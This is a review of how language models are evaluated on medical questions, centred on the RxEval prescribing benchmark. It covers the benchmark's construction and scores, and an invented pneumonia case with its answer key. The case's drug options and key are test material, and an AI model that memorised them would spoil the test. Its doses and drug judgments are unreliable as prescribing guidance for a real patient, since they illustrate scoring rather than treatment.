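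Cues matter more when a model lacks essential information. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 on questions with medical images, which were multiple choice like those in MedQA. The researchers selected 175 questions from the New England Journal of Medicine that clinicians agreed could not be answered properly without the image. GPT-5 got 66.3% right with the image and 37.7% without it, while guessing would give 20%. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the image because it usually refused to answer, as a careful doctor would if an X-ray were missing.

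Gu and colleagues then replaced the distractors with options from unrelated questions. Without the image, GPT-5's score fell as they replaced more distractors, reaching 20% when they had replaced all four. The original distractors had apparently made the answer easier to find, perhaps because of what the options had in common or because the set was in the model's training data. With the image, the same change raised the score to 90.9%, because unrelated options are easy to rule out. Any test with a fixed list of options, including RxEval, could have similar problems.

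### Taking the options away

Doctors don't normally choose a drug from a list of four, so several groups have removed the options and asked models to write their own answers. Singh and colleagues tested three models on FreeMedQA and found that they scored an average of 39.43 percentage points lower in free response than in multiple choice. *Pareto-Optimized Open-Source LLMs for Healthcare via Context Retrieval* (2024) reports a smaller drop on a free-response version of MedQA for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 than for Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B.

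Newer models still do much worse without answer options. In September 2026, *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Plus, on questions from MedQA and three other public benchmarks. The free-response test left out one benchmark, whose answers are only yes, no or maybe. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% with options to 50.9% without them. Most of the 14 were small or mid-range models, so the average is a poor guide to how far accuracy would fall for the best models.

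Part of this drop has nothing to do with shortcuts, because some exam questions have more than one correct answer without their options. For example, on the earlier cystic fibrosis question about a vitamin deficiency, a model without the four options could correctly describe night blindness from a lack of vitamin A and still fail, because the answer key lists slow clotting from a lack of vitamin K. Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options from all 2,576 questions in the three benchmarks, so their set probably includes questions like this. They had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, compare each answer with the answer key, and it could easily have marked an acceptable alternative wrong.

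*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) describes a more careful method. Its dataset has more than 38,000 questions, and it makes a question open-ended only if someone can answer it from the text alone. For other questions, it removes combined options such as "answers C and D are correct," so the test-taker has to pick out every correct answer. This is a little closer to deciding how many drugs a patient needs.

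The human comparison by Singh and colleagues is the best guide to how much of the drop is due to difficulty. Producing an answer is harder than recognizing one, and people also scored 22.29 points lower without options. The remaining 17 points are better evidence than the full drop that models depend on the options more than people do. However, even the newest of the three models, GPT-4o, is now far behind the best.

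The ability to recognize the right drug among four could still be useful, for instance in a system that reviews a doctor's draft orders. But a model that writes orders has to come up with the drug, so the lower free-response scores are more relevant for that purpose, even if they are somewhat too low.

### Memorized questions

A model trained on the MedQA questions may answer them from memory. Companies rarely publish their training data, so researchers look for indirect signs. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave each model only the four options of a question and had it reconstruct the question. A model that can recreate a specific patient's case from four drug names was probably trained on it. The strongest models did this for about one question in four.

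The researchers then compared each model's multiple-choice accuracy on the questions it could and couldn't reconstruct. If memory explained the high scores, accuracy should have dropped on the questions the model couldn't reconstruct, but it didn't. This is reassuring, though not conclusive. Nananukul and Kejriwal point out that a model may infer a question from its unusual options without remembering it, and that failing to reconstruct a question doesn't prove that the model never saw it. A model also needs to remember much less to pick the correct option than to reconstruct a whole case.

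Every model in the study scored lower on MedBullets than on MedQA. MedBullets is a set of licensing-style cases posted online since April 2022. The gap ranged from 5.5 to 16.2 points and was larger on average for the smaller model from each company. The lower scores could be due to less exposure to the MedBullets questions in training, or to the questions being harder.

New questions are a more direct test. In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026) had six leading models from late 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, write 300 very difficult questions in the style of specialty exams. A search of MedQA and other public sources found no exact or near copies. The same six models then scored between 85.7% and 91.7% on the questions. Five doctors answered a sample of 90 between them and got 85.6% right, so these questions, unlike the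 Glianorex ones, could be answered with medical knowledge.

Those scores may be a little too high. A question stayed in the test only if at least four of the six models judged it sound, which probably removed some questions where the models disagreed with the answer key. Even so, models that relied mainly on memorized questions could hardly have done this well. Memorization may still add a few points to MedQA scores, enough to change the order of the leading models.

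Smaller models seem to rely more on shortcuts. In *Context Matching is not Reasoning*, Wen, Lu and colleagues (2025) rearranged the options in exam questions that models had answered correctly. The larger models mostly still chose the right answer, but the small ones often didn't. Wen and colleagues attribute the small models' errors to memorized answers. A hospital that wants to run a small model on its own computers to keep patient data in-house should therefore be especially wary of a good MedQA score.

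### Small changes and missing answers

A model that understands a question should give the same answer when the wording changes but the medical content doesn't. Griot and colleagues cite a study in which swapping brand and generic drug names lowered performance by up to 10%. This is worrying for prescribing because hospitals commonly use both kinds of name.

Changing the order of the options had less clear effects. Gu and colleagues shuffled the options of their 175 image questions. Without the image, GPT-5's score fell from 37.7% to 32.0%, or by 10 questions, but with the image it rose by 8 questions. They treat the drop as a sign of shortcuts and put the rise down partly to chance, which could explain the drop just as well.

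The largest effects come from removing the correct answer. Bedi and colleagues took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers." A clinician checked whether this was now the right choice and approved 68 of the questions. Six models, instructed to reason step by step, then answered both versions.

| Model | Original version | Altered version | Net loss (of 68 questions) |
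|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 6 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 26 |

Bedi and colleagues see these results as evidence that the models match patterns rather than reason. There is a simpler explanation for at least some of the failures. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) argues that models may compare the options and choose the one that seems least wrong. This works in a normal exam, where one option is right, but fails when every specific option is wrong. In the same paper, models asked to judge the options one at a time as true or false often accepted wrong ones.

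Whichever explanation is right, the failure matters for prescribing because sometimes the doctor should prescribe none of the drugs under consideration. A model that always prefers some treatment to none can score very well on MedQA, where this habit rarely leads to a wrong answer, and still prescribe drugs that patients don't need.

Wen and colleagues found the same weakness in eight models, from small versions of Llama to OpenAI's o1. They used only questions that the models had previously answered correctly, and removed the correct option. All eight models often failed to recognize that none of the remaining options was correct, even when "None of the above" was listed. When only the instructions mentioned that there might be no correct option, most of the models responded correctly less than 40% of the time.

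Some altered questions may be harder or less fair than the originals. Exam questions usually ask for the best option, and once that option is removed, the second best may be defensible. The clinician in the study by Bedi and colleagues rejected 32 of the 100 altered questions, and another clinician might have rejected a few more. People didn't take the altered test, so nobody knows how far their scores would have fallen. Wen and colleagues expect people to do well on most of their altered questions, but they concede that adding "None of the above" while keeping the correct answer would confuse many people too, because of their test-taking habits.

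The same objection applies to another experiment by Gu and colleagues, who swapped the images in 40 questions so that a previously wrong option became the correct answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, though they acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to interpret. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such experiments, classes several as unlike real practice, for example because the tester deliberately misled the model. Failing a test in which the model is misled in ways no patient or colleague would attempt is a weak reason to distrust it on a ward.

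But all six models in the table answered the same 68 questions, so unfairness doesn't explain the differences between them. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost far fewer questions than the other four. Llama 3.3 lost 26 and DeepSeek-R1 lost 6, although their original scores were only 12 points apart. The ordinary MedQA score therefore didn't show a large difference in how well these models could reject a list of wrong answers.

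The reasoning models' smaller losses also suggest that newer models may do better, but these experiments used models from early 2025 or before. The more recent *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* reports that MedQA scores fell markedly when an automated system altered the questions in other ways to provoke errors. The system then altered open-ended health questions to mislead six of the best models, for instance by adding distracting stories or physically impossible measurements, and none of the models was robust.

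## How RxEval turns hospital records into prescribing questions

Before anyone tested chatbots on prescribing, computer scientists were training smaller programs on hospital records to recommend drugs, usually by predicting which classes of drug a patient received during a hospital stay. RxEval is meant to replace both that task and MedQA, and much of its design addresses what the drug-class task leaves out.

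### Predicting drug classes for a whole stay

In *GAMENet*, Shang, Xiao and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV. For each hospital stay, the network receives the patient's diagnosis and procedure codes, plus the codes and drugs from any earlier stays. It outputs a yes or no for each of 145 drug classes. The records cover 6,350 patients, each with more than one stay.

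The classes come from the Anatomical Therapeutic Chemical (ATC) system, in which longer codes stand for narrower groups of drugs. The full code for the blood thinner enoxaparin is B01AB05. GAMENet uses only the first four characters, B01A, which stand for drugs against blood clots in general.

One test patient had a brain tumor, high blood fats and gout. The answer key for the patient's first stay lists 15 codes for drug classes, including N02B for painkillers and fever reducers, N03A for epilepsy drugs and B01A for anti-clotting drugs. GAMENet predicted 11 of the 15 and no others. Shang and colleagues score predictions by Jaccard similarity, the number of classes in both the prediction and the doctors' orders divided by the number in either. For this stay it is 11/15, or 0.73.

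GAMENet averaged 0.45 over all test patients. A rule that repeats the drugs from the previous stay averaged 0.39, so a large part of the score requires no judgment about the current illness. For the second stay of the patient with the brain tumor, the rule found 13 of 14 classes and added two wrong ones, while GAMENet found 13 and added one.

*SafeDrug* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) used a similar set of records, with 131 drug classes and an average of 11.44 per stay. Its program also uses the drugs' chemical structure. Training penalizes the program when too many pairs of the drugs it recommends are on a list of 448 interacting pairs.

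Yang and colleagues' results show a problem with scoring a program by its agreement with doctors. About 8% of the drug pairs in the doctors' orders were on the list of interacting pairs. When they set the program's limit for such pairs to zero, its average similarity to the doctors' orders was 0.42. When they allowed 8%, it was 0.53. The more cautious version looked less accurate, but the score doesn't measure which version prescribed better. The cautious version may not have been better, since some interacting pairs are good practice if staff monitor the patient.

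Researchers still work on this task. *HADRec* (2026) predicts ATC codes from the diagnoses and procedures of the current stay and events from up to three earlier stays. *Clinical Evidence-Guided Residual Learning for Medication Recommendation with Dynamic DDI Regularization* (Li, Pan and Qi, 2026) uses similar inputs and beats the best of twelve earlier methods by about two percentage points on each of three patient databases. The task appeals to researchers partly because nobody has to write or check questions, so the same method works on any hospital's coded records.

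### What the older task loses

The first four characters of an ATC code are too coarse to identify a prescription. Heparin and enoxaparin both prevent blood clots and both fall under B01A, so a program gets the same credit for either. But the kidneys clear enoxaparin, so in patients with kidney failure it can build up and cause dangerous bleeding. Heparin depends much less on the kidneys and is usually safer for these patients. The same four characters also cover warfarin and low-dose aspirin, and they don't specify dose or route.

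A single list per stay also hides when and why doctors ordered each drug. For example, it would not show that a doctor ordered potassium on the third day because a blood test found a low level. RxEval compared the sets of drugs that doctors ordered at different times within the same stay and found an average overlap of only 0.054, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical sets).

Two sets of new orders can have no drugs in common even while the patient keeps taking mostly the same drugs. According to MIMIC's *prescriptions* page, each order has a start time and a stop time, so a drug ordered on Monday can continue on Tuesday without a new order. The low overlap is still a good argument against one list per stay, because it means that doctors decide about different drugs at different times.

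RxEval describes the older tests as merging all the decisions in a stay, but this isn't quite true of GAMENet. Its test counts only the drugs that doctors ordered in the first 24 hours, which Shang and colleagues considered the most critical period for treatment. This avoids much of the merging but leaves out every later change.

The inputs are a more serious problem. According to MIMIC's *diagnoses icd* page, the hospital bills for diagnoses at discharge, and trained staff assign the codes from the signed clinical notes. A program that uses these codes to predict the first day's drugs therefore receives diagnoses that the doctor may not have made by then. For example, if a patient arrived with unexplained chest pain and a scan later revealed a clot in the lungs, the program would have the clot diagnosis from the start.

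Ramadan and Liu (2025) found the same flaw in 37 of 92 studies that used MIMIC to predict outcomes within a hospital stay, and linked it to inflated accuracy. The problem is probably at least as bad in drug recommendation, which they did not study, because the final diagnosis often more or less determines the class of drug.

Rough, Zhang and colleagues had already come closer to the doctor's actual situation in *Predicting inpatient medication orders from electronic health record data* (2020). They used more than three million orders to train two models that predicted, at the moment of ordering, which of 990 drugs the doctor would choose. RxEval's developers turned this prediction of single orders into a test for language models and added the dose, the route and a list of tempting wrong answers.

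Ma, Ye and colleagues (2024) did test language models in *CLIBENCH*. The models read a patient's record as it stood at admission and had to name the first batch of drugs, which contained 18.44 drugs on average. They could answer in ordinary words. Software matched the answers to ATC codes, and Ma and colleagues scored them at four levels of detail.

Ma and colleagues deliberately left out later orders. Doctors can take the same steps in different sequences, and the steps they have already taken affect what they know when they make the next decision. The record contains only the sequence that happened, so it's hard to tell what a doctor should have ordered on the third day.

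### The prescription-level task

RxEval gets around this difficulty by keeping the real history fixed. Its developers take a hospital stay, cut off the record just before a doctor ordered drugs, and ask the model what to order next. For a time t during the stay, a question has four parts:

- P is the patient profile, which contains what was true before the stay, such as age, allergies, chronic illnesses and medicines taken at home.
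- H(<t) is the patient trajectory before t, with laboratory results, imaging reports, procedures and earlier medication orders, each with its time.
- O is the list of options, each of which is a medication order.
- Y(t) is the answer key, meaning the options in O that the patient's doctors ordered at t.

The model receives P, H(<t) and O and has to return a subset Ŷ of O. Its answer is completely right if Ŷ = Y(t).

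Because the history is fixed, we know what the doctor had already done and could have read in the record. The exact moment chosen is still a little arbitrary. A doctor who ordered a tablet at two o'clock could often just as well have ordered it at six, but the answer key contains only the two o'clock orders.

RxEval's options also leave out how often the patient takes the drug, although MIMIC has a field for the number of doses in 24 hours. Frequency matters for patients with weak kidneys. For example, doctors may keep the usual 750 mg dose of the antibiotic levofloxacin but give it every other day instead of daily, and RxEval can't distinguish the two schedules.

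The trajectory includes decisions to stop a drug, but the model never has to make one. Every question comes from a moment when a doctor ordered a drug, so the answer key always contains at least one. A model that prescribes too readily can lose points for choosing extra drugs, but it is never tested on a patient for whom every option is wrong.

### Building a question

The developers began with 11,257 moments in the MIMIC-IV records when doctors ordered drugs, and finished with 1,547 questions. Sampling removed some of the moments, and others failed a check. The developers used OpenAI's GPT-5 series for the steps that needed a language model, and have published the instructions they gave it.

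The patient profile comes from structured data and a clinical note. A model extracts only what was true before the stay, including the complaint that brought the patient in, the history of the illness, the examination before admission and medicines taken at home. It must copy the note's wording where possible and write "Unknown" where information is missing.

This step needs care because the note also covers the hospital stay. The instructions even let the model look for home medicines in the section on the hospital course. If a later finding gets into the profile, the question includes something the doctor didn't know at the time. Ma and colleagues faced the same risk in CliBench, and an expert checked every admission record in their test set by hand.

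Many hospital orders require little thought about the individual patient. To filter these out, the developers use a model to sort the drugs from each moment into three groups. An order is "reasoned" if something documented during the stay, such as a laboratory result or a deterioration, prompted a new drug or a significant change in dose or route. The other two groups are continued home medicines and routine orders, such as vitamins, vaccines and standard injections to prevent clots.

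A moment qualifies only if at least one order is reasoned and any justification for that order must cite an event in the hospital. The developers also exclude any moment at which the same drug name appears twice. This rule leaves out some realistic cases, such as the two simultaneous heparin prescriptions in the MIMIC stay that Johnson and colleagues plotted.

The filter makes RxEval a better test of reasoning about a patient's course but a less representative sample of what doctors order, which somewhat reduces its content validity. A hospital that wanted a model to handle routine orders would need different questions, since a model could be good at hard decisions and still routinely add unnecessary drugs.

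To cover the whole stay, the developers divide the qualifying moments of each admission into early, middle and late thirds and sample from each. In the final set, 31.4% of questions are early, 32.9% middle and 35.7% late. Early questions usually concern stabilizing the patient. By the late phase, doctors also have test results and the effects of earlier treatment to consider.

For each drug ordered at the chosen moment, a model then writes a chain of reasoning from the record to the order. Each step contains a fact, its place in the record, any earlier steps it depends on and the conclusion that follows. The model may not use the order itself as evidence.

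In RxEval's example, the drug is levofloxacin. The chain starts with an image that shows consolidation in the lower left lung, meaning that fluid or pus has filled the air spaces. This suggests pneumonia, so the patient needs an antibiotic. The patient is allergic to penicillin, which is a reason to avoid the whole family of related antibiotics called beta-lactams. The patient also has end-stage kidney disease, so the usual dose has to be changed.

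A model with separate instructions checks the chain. It looks up every fact in the record, confirms that no step uses an event from after the order, and judges whether the conclusions are medically correct and sufficient to justify this particular drug. It then passes the chain, returns it for revision or rejects it. It must reject a chain that uses hedged wording, such as "presumably," about the main reason for the drug. The whole moment fails if two chains contradict each other or if no chain starts from a new event in the hospital.

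This check removes orders that nobody could work out from the record. Doctors act partly on what they see and hear at the bedside, and it would be unfair to expect a model to guess that. But the check keeps only orders that a language model could explain, so the test may be easier for language models than one built from a random selection of orders.

The chain also provides the distractors, or wrong options. In the levofloxacin example, a reader who skips the step about the patient's penicillin allergy would naturally choose amoxicillin-clavulanate. It is a standard antibiotic for aspiration pneumonia, an infection that starts when food or fluid gets into the lungs, but amoxicillin is a penicillin.

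The instructions also suggest distractors that are from the right class but are the wrong drug for this patient, that suit a different phase of the treatment, or that treat a condition the patient has but that doesn't currently call for a new drug. Every distractor needs a realistic dose and route, and it must be clearly wrong rather than an acceptable alternative that the doctor didn't choose.

In a final check, a model labels each distractor as good, too easy or invalid. A distractor is too easy if someone could reject it without knowing anything about the patient, for example because it does the opposite of what the treatment should achieve. It is invalid if the argument against it relies on a fact missing from the record, a property the drug doesn't have, or the hospital not stocking the drug. If any distractor fails, the model writes new ones using the feedback.

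RxEval's distractors mislead someone who knows the drugs but has missed a detail in a long record, whereas those in MedQA's cystic fibrosis question mislead someone who has missed the diagnosis. Missing a detail is a realistic mistake, because a doctor who prescribes penicillin to an allergic patient usually knows the danger but hasn't noticed the allergy.

### Size and variety

RxEval's 1,547 questions come from 587 hospital stays by 584 patients, an average of 2.6 questions per stay. Questions about the same patient share a profile and much of the trajectory, so RxEval provides less independent evidence than 1,547 questions about different patients would. All of the patients were treated at the same Boston hospital.

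Within that limit, the cases are varied. The patients are aged 18 to 91, with a mean age of 59.5, and 53.7% are women. Emergencies account for 48% of the admissions, observation for 27% and planned admissions for 4%. Circulatory diseases are the most common type of diagnosis (21.1%), followed by injuries (12.1%) and digestive diseases (11.3%), but all 18 broad categories of diagnosis appear.

The questions include 969 different drugs, while the older tests had between 131 and 182 classes. Most of these drugs appear in fewer than five questions. The developers see this as a strength, since a model can't do well just by memorizing the most common prescriptions. But with so few questions about each uncommon drug, RxEval can't show whether a model is safe with any particular one.

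| | MedQA (English test set) | RxEval |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,273 | 1,547 |
| Options per question | 4 | 7.03 on average (5 to 23) |
| Correct options per question | 1 | 2.03 on average (1 to 18) |
| Median length | 239 tokens | 3,111 tokens |
| Origin of the answer key | Exam writers | Orders by the patient's doctors |

A typical RxEval question is about 13 times as long as a typical MedQA question, measured in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. One in twenty RxEval questions is longer than about 12,500 tokens, and the longest has 118,805. Much of the difference in length comes from the trajectory, which grows during the stay. The average number of events rises from 7.7 in early questions to 30.7 in late ones, and a single event can be a whole panel of laboratory results.

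The model isn't told how many options are correct, and 44.9% of the questions have more than one. Seven options form 128 possible subsets, so a subset picked at random would be exactly right less than 1% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess on MedQA.

### An invented patient with pneumonia

MIMIC's data agreement forbids sharing patient records, so RxEval's developers published a made-up case with the same structure as the real ones. A 68-year-old man arrives with a fever, a cough and shortness of breath. He has chronic lung disease, diabetes, moderate kidney disease, gout, high blood pressure and an irregular heartbeat, and he is allergic to penicillin. At home he takes warfarin to prevent clots from the irregular heartbeat, metformin and linagliptin for diabetes, amlodipine for blood pressure, allopurinol for gout, and several other medicines.

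On March 15, his doctors start two intravenous antibiotics, ceftriaxone and azithromycin, and give him fluids, insulin and heparin injections. They stop his warfarin and metformin. Imaging shows pneumonia in the lower right lung. His creatinine is 2.3 mg/dL, up from his usual 1.6 to 1.8, so his kidney function has worsened.

Over the next two days he improves. His white blood cell count, a sign of infection, falls from 18.6 to 11.8, and his creatinine falls to 1.9. The doctors switch azithromycin to tablets on March 16. On the morning of March 17, new imaging shows that the pneumonia is slightly better, and at 10:00 the doctors stop ceftriaxone. The question is which of nine orders are appropriate at 14:00 that day.

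The developers give the key without explanations, but the record and general knowledge of the drugs suggest the likely reasons.

| Option | In the key? | Facts that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| A. Levofloxacin, 750 mg by mouth | Yes | The pneumonia hasn't cleared, ceftriaxone has just ended, and he is well enough for tablets. Levofloxacin is not a penicillin. |
| B. Amoxicillin-clavulanate, 875 mg by mouth | No | It would suit the infection, but he is allergic to penicillin. |
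| C. Enoxaparin, 40 mg under the skin | Yes | He is ill in the hospital and no longer receives warfarin, so he may need protection against clots. |
| D. Metformin, 1,000 mg by mouth | No | His creatinine is still above its usual level, and metformin can be dangerous when the kidneys work poorly. |
| E. Allopurinol, 300 mg by mouth | Yes | He takes it at home for gout, and the hospital orders haven't included it so far. |
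| F. Gentamicin, 360 mg into a vein | No | It can damage the kidneys, and he is already improving without it. |
| G. Amlodipine, 5 mg by mouth | Yes | He takes it at home for high blood pressure, and the hospital orders haven't included it so far. |
| H. Warfarin, 5 mg by mouth | No | His blood still clots slowly from earlier doses, and levofloxacin can strengthen warfarin's effect. |
| I. Metoprolol, 25 mg by mouth | No | He didn't take it before, nothing new in the trajectory calls for it, and it can worsen breathing in some people with lung disease. |

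The options require different kinds of reading. The allergy in the patient profile is enough to reject amoxicillin-clavulanate. Rejecting metformin and gentamicin requires comparing the latest creatinine value with the patient's normal level. Choosing levofloxacin depends on recognizing that one of his antibiotics ended four hours earlier and that he has improved enough for tablets. Judging allopurinol and amlodipine requires noticing that both are on the list of home medicines but in none of the hospital orders.

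The older task would miss the difference between enoxaparin and warfarin, because both have the code B01A even though only one is in the answer key. It would also miss the difference between metformin and linagliptin, two diabetes drugs that share the code A10B. The doctors restarted linagliptin on the first day, while metformin is a wrong answer on the third.

Some of the answers are disputable even in this invented case. The record never shows that the heparin injections were stopped, and they serve the same purpose as enoxaparin. His blood pressure was low on arrival, at 98/62, and the trajectory contains no later reading to show that restarting amlodipine is safe.

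## How models score on RxEval and how much the patient's course matters

Unlike a MedQA answer, which is either right or wrong, an RxEval answer can be partly right. RxEval therefore reports five measures, all of which compare the options a model chose with the answer key.

### Scoring one answer

Suppose a model answers the pneumonia question with A, C and H, which are levofloxacin, enoxaparin and warfarin. The key is A, C, E and G. The model has found two of the four correct orders, missed allopurinol and amlodipine, and wrongly added warfarin. The table compares its scores with those of a model that chooses all nine options.

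| Measure | Definition | A, C, H | All nine options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Correct choices ÷ all choices the model made | 2/3 = 0.67 | 4/9 = 0.44 |
| Recall | Correct choices ÷ all options in the key | 2/4 = 0.50 | 4/4 = 1.00 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Jaccard | Correct choices ÷ options in the answer, the key or both | 2/5 = 0.40 | 4/9 = 0.44 |
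| Exact Match | 1 if the answer and the key are identical, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |

Choosing every option earns a higher F1 than the more sensible answer, even though it means giving a penicillin to an allergic patient. None of the measures reflects how dangerous a choice is. If the model had picked amoxicillin-clavulanate or metoprolol instead of warfarin, all five scores would have been the same.

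### Results for 16 models

The developers tested eight commercial models from OpenAI and Google and eight open models, which anyone can download. Three of the open models (marked with an asterisk) had extra medical training, which added only one or two points of F1 over comparable general models. The prompts included no worked examples, and the models had to reply with the option letters alone. Scores are percentages averaged over all 1,547 questions. The random baseline selects each option with probability one half.

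| Model | Exact Match | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.1 | 76.5 | 84.6 | 77.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.9 | 79.2 | 70.3 | 71.9 |
| GPT-5 | 48.7 | 80.4 | 69.0 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 40.0 | 74.2 | 75.3 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 42.7 | 76.5 | 72.3 | 71.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.1 | 67.1 | 85.8 | 70.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6 | 71.1 | 76.5 | 70.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.0 | 70.4 | 75.9 | 67.3 |
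| GPT-4o | 21.7 | 57.9 | 68.3 | 58.9 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-72B* | 10.3 | 50.7 | 78.5 | 57.3 |
| MedGemma-27B* | 16.7 | 55.3 | 68.5 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.9 | 49.8 | 75.2 | 56.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 9.8 | 50.7 | 68.9 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.1 | 49.8 | 65.7 | 53.0 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B* | 2.7 | 39.0 | 71.7 | 46.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 36.7 | 71.5 | 45.2 |
| Random | 1.1 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 31.3 |

F1 scores on RxEval range from 45.18 to 77.10, a much wider spread than the leading models show on MedQA. In the full results, GPT-5 reaches 48.70% on Exact Match and GPT-5.4 reaches 47.90%, both above the 46.10% that RxEval's abstract gives as the best. The abstract's figure is the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which leads on F1. With 1,547 questions, chance can move an Exact Match score by about 2.5 points either way, so the order of these three models on that measure is uncertain. Gemini's five-point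 lead on F1 is more likely to be real.

The two measures favor different habits. GPT-5 has high precision and lower recall, so it tends to choose too few orders, while Gemini 3 Flash tends to choose too many. On questions with a single correct order, which make up 55.1% of the test, GPT-5 was exactly right 69.2% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash only 36.7%. Together with the overall scores, these figures imply that GPT-5 was exactly right about 24% of the time on questions with several correct orders, and Gemini 3 Flash about 35%. GPT-5's higher overall Exact Match therefore depends on the large number of questions with only one correct order.

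F1 makes the weak models at the bottom of the table look better than they are. The random baseline's precision implies that about 27% of a question's options are correct on average. Choosing every option on every question would therefore give an F1 of roughly 42, only three points below Llama 3.1 8B, whose Exact Match is barely above random choice.

The developers say that RxEval tracks progress between generations of models. This holds for some models: GPT-5 scored 12.9 points of F1 above GPT-4o, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 6.9 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro. But GPT-5.4 scored only 0.1 points above GPT-5, and its Exact Match score was slightly lower.

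Newer models have come out since RxEval was published in May 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Freyer and colleagues tested on MedQA. Nobody seems to have published RxEval scores for these models, so an F1 of 77 may not be the best that current models can do.

Results from other tests give a rough idea of what to expect. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), a system called MIRA-v2 chose treatments for 355 patients with conditions such as an inflamed gallbladder or pancreas. It scored 65.6 with GPT-OSS-120B and 79.7 with Claude Sonnet 5, while the care documented in the records scored 81.4. But it chose among broad categories such as antibiotics, painkillers and intravenous fluids, which is much easier than naming a drug, dose and route.

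Yang, Vrettos and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine*, tested four models that give a probability for each option immediately, without writing out any reasoning. On a score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model on each task averaged 0.94 for medical knowledge but 0.83 for judgments that combine several facts about a patient. The second figure is uncertain because it rests on few tasks. One of the four models was a version of GPT-6 Luna, and the ordinary GPT-6 Luna, which can reason before it answers, was about four percentage points more accurate. Newer models are thus probably still worse at clinical judgment than at recall, at least when they answer without reasoning.

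### Late questions and long answer keys

If RxEval tests how well a model follows a patient's course, questions from late in the stay should be harder, because by then the trajectory contains about four times as many events. Fourteen of the 16 models scored lower on late questions than early ones, but the average drop was only 2.6 points of F1. Gemini 3 Flash dropped the most, from 75.1 to 68.3. The developers write that the strongest models drop less, citing Gemini 3.1 Pro, which dropped 1.7 points, and GPT-5, which stayed level. GPT-5.4 doesn't fit this pattern, since it dropped 4.0 points.

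Each phase has only about 500 questions, so a drop of two or three points for a single model could easily be chance. The agreement among 14 models is weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be, because they all answered the same questions. The late questions may happen to be a little harder for reasons unrelated to the length of the history.

Length can also lower scores by itself. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put irrelevant text between the facts of a problem and the question about them. With about 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B still reproduced the facts word for word in 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Larger models often lost less accuracy. GPT-4o lost one percentage point on the same kind of problem when the researchers inserted 30,000 tokens of blank space.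 A typical RxEval question has only about 3,100 tokens, so length probably has a small effect there, but the drop that needs explaining is also small.

The number of correct orders has a much larger effect. GPT-5's Exact Match fell from 69.2% on questions with one correct order to 6.0% on questions with seven or more, and no model exceeded 20% on the latter. Most of this fall is expected because an exact match requires finding every correct order. GPT-5's average recall is about 69%, so if it had that chance of finding each of seven orders, independently, it would find all seven only 0.69⁷ ≈ 7% of the time, and an exact match also requires adding no wrong ones. Even a good model will therefore rarely match everything a doctor ordered for patients who need many drugs, but the result doesn't show that these patients are harder to reason about.

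### Oversight errors and reasoning errors

The developers examined wrong answers from GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and described two kinds of mistake, illustrating each with two cases. In an oversight error, the model ignores information stated plainly in the record. In a reasoning error, it fails to draw a conclusion from the information in the record.

| Kind of error | Model | What it chose | What it missed, according to the developers |
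|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | GPT-5.4 | Enoxaparin | The patient has a documented heparin allergy |
| Oversight | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Dextrose 50%, a concentrated sugar solution | Blood sugar is already raised, at 151 mg/dL |
| Reasoning | GPT-5.4 | Magnesium sulfate into a vein | Creatinine is 2.3 mg/dL, so the kidneys may not clear the magnesium |
| Reasoning | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Labetalol into a vein, for high blood pressure | Alcohol withdrawal is causing the high blood pressure |

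The distinction is useful because the two kinds of error call for different remedies, but some cases don't fit it neatly. Recognizing the first error requires knowing that enoxaparin is a type of heparin, as well as reading the record. In the second case, the model may have noticed the blood sugar. Hospitals often keep dextrose on order for patients who receive insulin, in case their sugar falls too low.

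The magnesium case is debatable too. In the developers' own invented pneumonia case, the doctors give 2 grams of intravenous magnesium sulfate on the second day, when the patient's creatinine is 2.0. Raised creatinine calls for caution with magnesium, but evidently doesn't always rule it out. Four selected cases also can't show how common each kind of error is.

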